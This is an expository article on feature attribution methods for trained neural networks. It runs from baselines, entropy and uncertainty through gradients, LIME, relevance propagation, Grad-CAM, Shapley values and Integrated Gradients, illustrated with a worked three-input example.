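# Feature attribution for trained neural networks, and its proposed grounding in information theory and uncertainty

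## What it means to attribute a decision to input features

Feature attribution is a way of explaining one output of a trained machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a numerical score for how much that part mattered. When a neural network labels a photograph "bird", an attribution method scores the pixels, and the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture. When a network rates a loan application, the method scores the applicant's income, debts and age.

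Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation tools. They found that 70.6% had used feature attribution, more than any other class of explanation, and the answers covered 16 techniques. These techniques often give conflicting results. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, ran nine well-known ones on a single picture of a bird and got markedly different heat maps. Researchers have no agreed definition of a correct score that could settle which map is right, and they have looked for one in several fields, including information theory and the study of uncertainty.

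### Networks, features and scores

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, the most common way to train one, developers collect examples that pair an input with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs come close to those answers. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a network that predicts from age and existing illnesses whether a patient in critical care will die. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network is a function f that turns any input x into an output f(x). For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the output is usually one score or probability per class, and an explanation concerns one of those numbers, such as the probability of "bird".

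A feature is one part of the input that receives a score. It can be a pixel, an image region, a column in a table or a token (a word or piece of a word). The person asking for the explanation has some choice in how to divide the input, since the same photograph can be treated as a million pixels or as fifty regions.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping that takes an input and a model and returns one real number per feature. That number is the feature's attribution. A method that gave every feature a zero would satisfy this definition, so extra conditions are needed to narrow down the methods. The most common is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus its output for some reference input. If a network gives 0.9 for a patient and 0.2 for the reference, the scores must add up to 0.7, and a feature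 that pushed the output down gets a negative score. Feature selection is closely related to attribution but returns a set of features without numbers. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes selection as an answer to a "why?" question and attribution as a measure of relative importance.

Feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is computed after training and doesn't change the network. The alternative is a model with built-in interpretability, such as a short list of rules, whose logic people can read directly. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes the trade-off between the two. Post-hoc methods run separately from the model, which makes them portable but also means they can misdescribe how it works. Built-in interpretability is more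 reliable, although often only experts can follow the result. There is little choice for large language models because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note, nobody knows how to build one that is interpretable by design.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model, so it would give age a single score for the critical-care network. A local explanation describes one decision, so age can matter a lot for one patient and hardly at all for another. Most of the debate over attribution is about local scores.

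### Why an absent feature needs a stand-in

A natural way to find out how much a feature mattered is to remove it and see how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods based on this idea. Most networks need all of their inputs, however, so a removed feature's value has to be replaced. The replacement values, which can be fixed or random, are called the baseline.

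Covert and colleagues list many ways to choose what replaces a removed feature. The simplest is to put in a zero, or a default such as grey for a missing pixel. Some image methods blur the region instead, which removes detail but leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, so the supposedly removed pixels still influence the result. Other methods fill the gap with random values many times and average the outputs. They may draw those values from the whole dataset, ignoring the remaining features, or only from cases that match them.

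A baseline of zero is often not neutral. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) gives an example from manometry, which measures pressure inside the digestive tract. Low intensity there means that the normal muscle contractions are absent, so a blank baseline can itself be a medical finding. The problem is general because a baseline has to be a possible input, as *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) explains, and so a missing feature can't be distinguished from one that happens to have the baseline value. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by hiding features at random during training, so that the network learns to treat zero as a sign of absence, but this doesn't help with a network that has already been trained without that step.

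The choice of baseline can change the scores even when the function and input stay the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the function f = x1 · x2 at the input (1,1), where the output is 1. Against the baseline (0,0), a standard method gives each feature a score of 1/2, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Against the baseline (1,0), the same method gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1, because only x2 differs from its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

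Given a baseline, a value function assigns any subset of the features a number that measures the worth of knowing only those features.

### The three-input example

A very small network makes these ideas concrete. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes

f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3).

The output f is 1 when x1 is 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. Suppose the inputs are three independent fair coin tosses, and we want to explain the decision at (1,1,0), where f = 1. The value of a subset of features is the probability that f = 1 when those features are fixed at their values in (1,1,0) and the others stay random.

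| Known features | What one knows | Probability that f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 0.375 |
| {1} | x1 = 1 | 0.75 |
| {2} | x2 = 1 | 0.5 |
| {3} | x3 = 0 | 0.25 |
| {1,2} | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 1 |
| {1,3} | x1 = 1, x3 = 0 | 0.5 |
| {2,3} | x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | 0.5 |
| all | the whole input | 1 |

The probability in the top row is 0.375 because three of the eight equally likely inputs give an output of 1. Learning that x1 = 1 doubles it. Learning that x3 = 0 lowers it, because that rules out one of the two ways to get an output of 1. Knowing x1 and x2 together determines the output, whatever x3 is.

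Because the inputs are independent, drawing the random values from all cases or only from matching ones gives the same result, so the example avoids the dispute over which to use. A fixed baseline would still change the table. If absent features become 0, the output is 1 only when both x1 and x2 are among the known features, and the scores have to add up to 1 instead of 0.625. If absent features become 1, every row of the table is 1, which leaves a total of 0 to divide among the features.

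### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Several theories of attribution measure what a feature reveals in bits, a unit from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome. For an outcome X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The suit of a card drawn at random has 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. The output of the three-input example is 1 with probability 0.375, so its entropy is 0.954 bits.

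KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two distributions. It is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes that follow a distribution p with a code made for another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2019) illustrates divergence with a deck missing its black cards. A player who still expects four equally likely suits uses 2 bits to record each card's suit. One bit would be enough to tell hearts from diamonds, so the divergence is the 1 extra bit. Divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the expected and actual distributions are the same. It is also asymmetric. If the player expects only red cards but the deck is full, their code has no way to record a spade, and the divergence is infinite.

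Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once one knows Y. In Chodrow's full deck the colour of a card cuts the uncertainty about its suit from 2 bits to 1, and so carries 1 bit of information about the suit. The card's face value carries none. In the three-input example x1 carries 0.549 bits about the output, while x2 and x3 carry only 0.049 bits each.

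These figures are averages over all the values a feature could take, while a local explanation concerns the one value it did take. On average, learning a feature's value never increases uncertainty about the output, but learning a particular value can. Learning that x2 = 1 raises the probability from 0.375 to 0.5 and the entropy from 0.954 bits to 1 bit. KL divergence is one way to measure the effect of a single value. The shift in the output's distribution is 0.420 bits on learning that x1 = 1 and 0.678 bits on learning that x1 = 0. The average of the two is the mutual information, 0.549 bits.

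### Two kinds of uncertainty

The network in the example gives a definite answer for every complete input. Real networks mostly output probabilities, and a probability near one half can have two different sources. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and remains however much training data is added. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model and can be reduced with more data. In an example from Sokol and colleagues, recording more tosses of a coin gives a better estimate of whether it is biased, but the next toss stays unpredictable. They add that a new feature, unlike more examples, can sometimes reduce aleatoric uncertainty by separating cases that used to look alike.

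To measure the two parts, researchers often train an ensemble, which is a set of copies of one network that start from different random parameters. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses ten. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' predictions, and its uncertainty splits as follows:

- total uncertainty = the entropy of the mean prediction
- aleatoric uncertainty = the mean of the members' entropies
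- epistemic uncertainty = total minus aleatoric

The last quantity is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of ensemble member. It is large when the prediction depends strongly on which member makes it.

If the two members of an ensemble predict "bird" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the mean prediction is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.469 bits. That is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic. If both members instead predict 0.5, the mean and the total stay the same, but each member's entropy is 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The averaged prediction alone does not distinguish the two cases, although more training data might help in the first and would probably not help in the second.

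Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the type of model and the features it receives. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects that mutual information measures divergence, not ignorance. This is a serious objection, because ten ensemble members that all make the same mistake have an epistemic uncertainty of zero. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two terms are too few for all the ideas researchers use them to express.

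### What would make a score right?

Checking a prediction is easy in principle. If the network outputs "bird", one can look at the picture. An attribution has no known correct answer to check against, and the three-input example shows that missing data is not the only reason. We know everything about that network, yet it is still unclear how much x3 mattered at (1,1,0). Learning that x3 = 0 lowers the probability that the output is 1 by 0.125 for someone who knows nothing else, by 0.25 for someone who already knows x1, and not at all for someone who knows both x1 and x2. All three statements are true, and none of them obviously gives the right score for x3.

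Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask when a feature should count as irrelevant. They find several meanings: the function may not depend on the feature, the feature may carry no information about the outcome, leaving it out may not reduce predictive accuracy, or changing it in the world may not affect the outcome. Even in ordinary cases, a feature can be irrelevant in one sense but not another. A barometer reading is informative about tomorrow's weather, but moving the needle does not change the weather. Raskutti and colleagues treat the meanings as separate scientific questions and do not try to choose the best one.

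Haufe and colleagues complain that popular attribution methods consist of an algorithm with no stated problem behind it, so the algorithm ends up defining the importance it is supposed to measure. If importance is defined this way, no score can be wrong. A survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives the complaint some support. They had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 77% proposed a new method and 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. The percentages are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own reading on 88% of a sample of just 25 answers.

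The foundational question is what makes a feature score right or wrong, and there are four main answers. Supporters of axioms hold that a score is right if it comes from a rule that meets the conditions for dividing credit fairly, such as completeness. On the information-theoretic view, a score is right if it measures how much information the feature provides about the network's decision. Those who start from uncertainty want explanations to rest on how certain the model is and why, so a score has to reflect the model's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Sceptics doubt that any such standard would help much, because they think scores for single decisions reveal little about how a complex network works.

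## How the standard methods compute feature scores

Most attribution methods in use today are based on methods published before 2018. Occlusion and LIME need only the network's outputs, while gradients, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM also use its internal calculations.

### Gradients

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. The score of feature i is the partial derivative of the output at the input x:

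φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

A score of 3 means that raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Scoring all features at once takes one forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which works back from the output to the input.

The three-input example accepts only zeros and ones, so it has no derivative until we extend it to the values in between. A natural extension is

f = x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3),

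which agrees with the original at all eight inputs. Its three derivatives are x2 + x3 − x2x3, x1(1 − x3) and x1(1 − x2), so the scores at (1,1,0) are (1,1,0). The score of x3 is 0 because x2 = 1 already satisfies the OR. The extension is itself a choice, however. Writing x1² in place of x1 changes none of the eight outputs but doubles the score of x1.

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a small gradient. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 lifts the output from 0 to 0.993, but the curve has flattened by then and its slope is only 0.034. Some methods multiply the gradient by the feature's value. In a linear network, this product is the feature's contribution to the total, but in Sarpong and Commey's example it is still 0.034 because x is 1. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that with this multiplication,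 if black pixels have the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

Gradient maps of photographs also look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and the network's classification stayed correct, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

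φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ).

SmoothGrad produced the best-looking maps with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 samples changed them little. The maps were judged by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with. The paper acknowledges that the noisy maps made without SmoothGrad might faithfully describe the network.

Sarpong and Commey show that the averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, so SmoothGrad in effect explains a slightly different function. In the three-input example, the blurring makes no difference on average, and the scores are again (1,1,0). In images, SmoothGrad's random perturbations can push pixels outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to these invalid inputs, and puts its proportion at about 12.6% in a simple experiment.

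### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one part of the input and records how far the output falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced).

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion for image networks by sliding a patch across the picture. In the three-input example, setting x1 or x2 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, while x3 is already 0, so setting it to 0 has no effect. The scores are therefore (1,1,0), the same as the gradient's. They match because the extended function is linear in each input when the others are held fixed, so the slope equals the full effect of moving that input from 0 to 1.

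Gradient and occlusion scores can differ at other inputs. At (1,0,0) the output is 0 and the gradient is (0,1,1), because raising either x2 or x3 would raise the output. Occlusion gives (0,0,0), because removing x1 leaves the output at 0 and the other two inputs are already 0.

Occlusion can also underrate redundant features. At (1,1,1) it gives both x2 and x3 a score of 0, because removing either one alone leaves the decision unchanged, although removing both would change it. At (1,1,0) the scores are too high. They add up to 2, but the output is only 1 higher than at (0,0,0), so they violate completeness.

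### Local surrogate models

LIME removes many parts at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw random masks, each of which switches some parts off. In a picture, a missing patch turns grey.
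3. Run the network on every masked input.
4. Weight each result by its closeness to the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model g with at most K nonzero weights by minimising Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² over the masks z. The weights of g are the scores.

LIME keeps the explanation short by limiting it to K parts. It first picks these parts with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

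The closeness weighting can change the scores considerably. In the three-input example at (1,1,0), with 0 for absent features, only x1 and x2 can be switched off. That gives four masks, and the output is 1 for the full input and 0 for the other three. If each feature removed multiplies a mask's weight by r, a linear model with a constant term gives x1 and x2 a score of 1/(1 + r) each. The scores are 1/2 when all masks count equally (r = 1) and 0.8 when r is 1/4, and they approach 1, the occlusion result, as r approaches 0. The formula that Ribeiro and colleagues print has no constant term, and without one the same masks give scores between 1/3 and 1/2.

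Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one post gave weight to words such as "Posting". The classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset, in which "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly always in the atheism class. They also note that switching patches on and off can't reveal why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture. And if the network is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will describe it well, so they suggest reporting how well g fits the masked results. Because the masks are random, scores can also vary between runs, and Bayesian versions of LIME estimate the uncertainty of each score.

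### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then repeats this until it reaches the input. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. In the common ReLU design it passes on the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let zᵢ be the contribution of input i, meaning its value times its weight. If the neuron has received relevance R, the basic rule gives input i

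Rᵢ = R · zᵢ / Σₖ zₖ.

If an input feeds several neurons, its score is the sum of its shares from all of them. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, except for the shares assigned to biases, the constants that many neurons add to their sums.

Other rules treat positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives the αβ-rule, which without biases is

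Rᵢ = R · (α zᵢ⁺/Σₖ zₖ⁺ − β zᵢ⁻/Σₖ zₖ⁻), with α − β = 1,

where z⁺ is the size of a positive contribution and z⁻ the size of a negative one. Take a neuron with contributions of 3, 1 and −1, whose output and relevance are both 3:

| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 3 |
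| α = 1, β = 0 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3, 1 and −3.9, their sum is 0.1, and the rule splits a relevance of 3 into scores of 90, 30 and −117. The ε-rule, a common fix, adds a small constant to the denominator.

LRP needs to know how the network is wired as well as what it computes. One ReLU network for the three-input example is

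f = ReLU(x1 + h1 − h2 − 1), where h1 = ReLU(x2 + x3) and h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1).

At (1,1,0), the basic rule gives (1,1,0) and assigns the remaining −1 to the bias. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions and gives (1/2,1/2,0). If two hidden neurons each copy x1, and the output neuron uses 2x1 − x1 in place of x1, every output stays the same, but the second rule's scores change to (2/3,1/3,0).

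### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains convolutional networks, which analyse images by sliding small filters across them. The responses of one filter form a grid called an activation map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the maps from the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects but the grid still records where they are. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each map Aₖ to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

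αₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions,

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).

If two filters respond with 2 and 3 at some position and their weights are 0.5 and −0.4, the sum is −0.2, and the ReLU turns it into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture. In the networks they used, the heat map was a grid of 14 by 14 cells stretched over the photograph, so Grad-CAM scores regions. Its scores don't add up to the output. Averaging the gradient can also produce a map that misrepresents the prediction, and a later variant, HiResCAM, leaves that step out.

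### What each method costs and leaves to the user

| Method | Runs of the network | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | one forward, one backward | whether to multiply by the input |
| SmoothGrad | one forward and one backward per noisy copy, often 50 | amount of noise, number of copies |
| Occlusion | one forward, plus one per part | size of the parts, replacement values |
| LIME | one forward per mask, often thousands | parts, replacement values, number of masks, σ, K |
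| LRP | one forward, one backward | a rule for each layer |
| Grad-CAM | one forward, part of one backward | which layer to use |

The user also has to choose which output to explain. *Playing the Network Backward* reports how many seconds each method took per image for a modern image network on one graphics processor. The gradient took 0.02 seconds, a version of LRP took 0.08, and SmoothGrad with 50 copies took 1.12. A sampling version of SHAP, which fits a regression like LIME's but takes its weights from game theory, took 6.71 seconds with the image divided into 80 patches.

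### The methods as local approximations

Many of these recipes turn out to be versions of one procedure. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular methods all fit a simple model g to the network f around the input x:

g* = the g that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)].

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood in which g should match f. The loss ℓ measures how much g and f differ. In all eight methods, g is linear and its weights are the feature scores.

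SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input and matches the slopes of g to those of f. The gradient is the limit of this procedure as the noise shrinks to zero. LIME and occlusion switch features off and match outputs instead of slopes. SHAP's regression and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input, also fit the scheme, but Grad-CAM does not. Han and colleagues tested the theory on a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. For 100 test cases, the scores from standard software closely matched those from the corresponding approximation.

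This explains why the methods disagree even though none of them contains a mistake. Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well g fits in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any model of its type could achieve over all inputs. In the three-input example, the linear model x1 + x2 − 1, whose weights are the scores (1,1,0), gives the right output at (1,1,0) and at every input that differs from it in one place. It gets three of the other four inputs wrong, and a better explanation of those four would need different weights.

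The theory doesn't specify which neighbourhood to use. Han and colleagues offer a partial test, which is that an explanation of a linear network should recover the network itself. For f = 3x1 at x1 = 2, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass because they return the weight, 3. Occlusion, LIME and Integrated Gradients fail because they return 6, the weight times the value. But 6 correctly measures how much x1 contributes compared with an input of 0, and Smilkov and colleagues consider it a sensible measure of importance in a linear system. Han and colleagues also show that a small change to the loss would turn the 6 into a 3, so their test settles a convention about units more than a disagreement about the network.

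Experiments don't easily settle which method is best, because the result can depend on how the features are altered. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method had scored lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. The methods that switch features off or scale them towards zero did best when the features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added.

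### Tokens and passages in language models

According to Han and colleagues, none of the eight methods is well suited to inputs that take several discrete values, such as text. A token comes from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". Language models get around this by turning each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. The gradient then has one value for each number in the list, and the user has to combine these values into a single score, for example by taking the gradient's overall size or its dot product with the embedding.

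Ablation avoids the problem by hiding text. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer questions using supplied documents. In one example, the question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model learned in training that the answer is Newport, but a supplied document gives Ankara. Ablation explains the model's answer by masking each token in turn and recording how the answer's probability changes. ContextCite, a method from 2024, masks whole sentences instead, so there are fewer features to test and each is a statement a reader can check.

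An answer often has several tokens, each with its own probability. Sun and colleagues explain the first token, while other recent work extends attribution to complete answers. Separate scores can miss relations between words, so some methods score pairs of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a fact-checking case in which the name "Rodney" in a claim matters because it matches the name in the evidence.

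Most language models are transformers, which update each token's representation with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. These attention weights are available after a single forward pass, and many researchers have used them as scores. But quite different attention weights can lead to almost the same prediction, so a large weight doesn't prove that a token had much influence. MechLight, which Sun and colleagues propose, is more selective and draws on the attention units that matter most for using the supplied text.

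Relevance propagation needs new rules for transformers because the older rules no longer keep total relevance constant. The attention weights depend on the input, and so do the averages that the network uses to rescale its activations. One solution treats both as constants for the given input and passes relevance back only through the token information that the attention weights combine. The resulting scores reflect the information the model used from each token, but not why it attended to that token. AttnLRP, from 2024, also passes relevance back through the calculation of the attention weights.

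*Playing the Network Backward*, the most recent attempt to unify the backward methods, treats the backward pass as a game between two players. Play starts at the output neuron and moves towards the input, and a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. A feature's score is the weight of the paths that reach it on one player's turn minus the weight of those that reach it on the other's. In one version, the next neuron is chosen at random with probability proportional to the size of the connection, the players decide only whether to stop or continue, and optimal play gives exactly the gradient. In another, the players choose the route and receive a bonus for varying it, and the standard bonus gives exactly the scores of the αβ-rules. A smaller bonus concentrates the scores on the strongest connections, and a larger one spreads them over more of the input. The exact results hold for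 ReLU networks, and for transformers when the attention weights are held fixed. The paper doesn't call any one game correct, because the network's architecture doesn't determine which game to play.

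## The case for axioms: sharing out credit fairly

Nobody can observe a pixel's true score, so supporters of axioms list the properties that any acceptable score must have and derive a method from them. Economists divide shared costs in the same way. If several towns build a water system together, nobody can measure each town's true share of the bill, but the towns can agree that the shares should cover the cost and that a town that uses no water should pay nothing.

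In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms because they could not find a convincing way to test attribution methods by experiment. One common test alters the highest-scored pixels and checks that the output falls. But the output may fall only because the altered picture looks unlike anything the network saw in training. Another test checks whether the high scores lie on the object in the picture. But in one photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the leaf also scored highly, and the network may really have used it. When a method does badly on such tests, the fault may lie with the method, the network or the altered data. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom avoids this problem because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, it doesn't depend on a particular dataset or architecture.

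### Shapley values

The best-known axioms come from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how a group of players should divide what they earn together. In attribution the players are the features, and the value function v stands for the earnings. There are four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the value of all the features minus the value of none. This is completeness, stated for a value function.
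- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets 0.
- **Linearity:** if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Only one rule satisfies all four. For n features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average change in v on learning feature i, taken over all the orders in which one could learn the features.

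The three-input example has six orders. Each row below follows one of them through the table of probabilities for the decision at (1,1,0).

| Order of learning | Change from x1 | Change from x2 | Change from x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
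| x3, x2, x1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.292 | −0.083 |

The averages add up to 0.625, the difference between the output of 1 and the starting probability of 0.375. There are several true answers to how much x3 mattered, and the axioms require combining them into one by averaging over the orders.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that no other rule satisfies the axioms. The proof breaks v into simple games, each of which has value 1 when every feature in a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group get 0 by the null-player axiom, and the members split the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Any value function is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity then determines every feature's score. In the example, x1 alone contributes 0.375, the pair x1 and x2 adds 0.125, the pair x1 and x3 adds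 −0.125, and all three together add another 0.125. The score of x1 is therefore 0.375 + 0.125/2 − 0.125/2 + 0.125/3 = 0.417, as before.

### SHAP and KernelSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values with the model's expected output given the known features as the value function. The averages in the table are exact SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, relevance propagation and several other methods explain a decision as a sum of one term per feature, and argued that only Shapley values give this sum three desirable properties. Local accuracy is their name for completeness. Missingness means that absent features get a score of 0. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every subset, the feature's score doesn't fall.

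Their list leaves out symmetry, which they considered redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) disproves this with a network that multiplies three inputs. Always revealing the inputs in the order x1, x2, x3 satisfies all three properties but gives nearly all the credit to x3. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) corrects the mistake by keeping symmetry. It proves that Shapley values are the only scores that combine symmetry with efficiency and a strong form of consistency, so linearity doesn't need to be assumed separately.

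Computing the scores exactly takes 2ⁿ values of v, which is more than a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP gets round this with a regression like LIME's. It fits a linear model to the values of v, using the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

where C(n,|S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the fitted model has to match both exactly. With ten features, a subset of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the regression return the Shapley values, while LIME's weights, chosen by rule of thumb, generally do not. In practice KernelSHAP samples the subsets, and it usually fills in absent features as if all features were independent.

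In the three-input example, the six remaining subsets all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression again gives (0.417, 0.292, −0.083). When only x1 and x3 are known, it predicts a probability of 0.708, but the true probability is 0.5. The axioms determine only how to compress the eight subset values into three scores, which cannot reproduce them all.

Deep SHAP, a faster version, works through the network layer by layer and so loses the guarantees. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a network that multiplies three inputs, evaluated at (1,1,1) with a baseline of zeros. Deep SHAP gives (1/4,1/4,1/2) if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, and (1/2,1/4,1/4) if it multiplies x2 and x3 first. The Shapley values for the whole network are 1/3 each in both cases.

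### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan began with two axioms of their own. Sensitivity means that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates sensitivity because it can be 0 where the output has levelled off. Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. Relevance propagation violates this axiom because its scores can change when one neuron is replaced by two that together have the same effect.

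Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

It satisfies both axioms, along with completeness, linearity, symmetry and the null-player axiom. It also takes little compute, because 20 to 300 gradients are usually enough to approximate the integral, however many features there are.

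For the three-input example we use the extension f = x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3). From the baseline (0,0,0) the path to (1,1,0) is (t,t,0). The derivatives for x1 and x2 both equal t along it and average 1/2, while x3 never moves, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The path from (0.5,0.5,0.5) is ((1+t)/2, (1+t)/2, (1−t)/2), and the scores are

- x1: 0.5 × the average of (3 + t²)/4 = 0.417
- x2: 0.5 × the average of (1 + t)²/4 = 0.292
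- x3: −0.5 × the average of (1 − t²)/4 = −0.083

These are exactly the Shapley values. The reason is that the formula for f never multiplies an input by itself. When the inputs are independent, the expected output of such a function equals its output at the average inputs, so f(0.5,0.5,0.5) is 0.375, the starting probability. In the same way, f at a point a fraction t along the path equals the expected output when each feature is known with probability t and is otherwise a coin toss. The gradient term for a feature therefore measures what that feature adds to a random subset in which each of the others appears with probability t. Averaged evenly over t, a subset of k other features gets the weight

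∫₀¹ tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ dt = k!(n − 1 − k)!/n!,

which is the Shapley weight. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, describe a whole family of scores that average over t in other ways. Using only t = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, here (0.406, 0.281, −0.094). It satisfies every axiom except efficiency, since it adds up to 0.594.

The scores from (0,0,0) are also Shapley values, for a value function that sets absent features to 0. Changing the baseline therefore changes the comparison but not the rule for sharing credit. Since x3 is 0, it contributes nothing when compared with 0. It counts against the decision when compared with a coin toss, because a 0 makes an output of 1 less likely.

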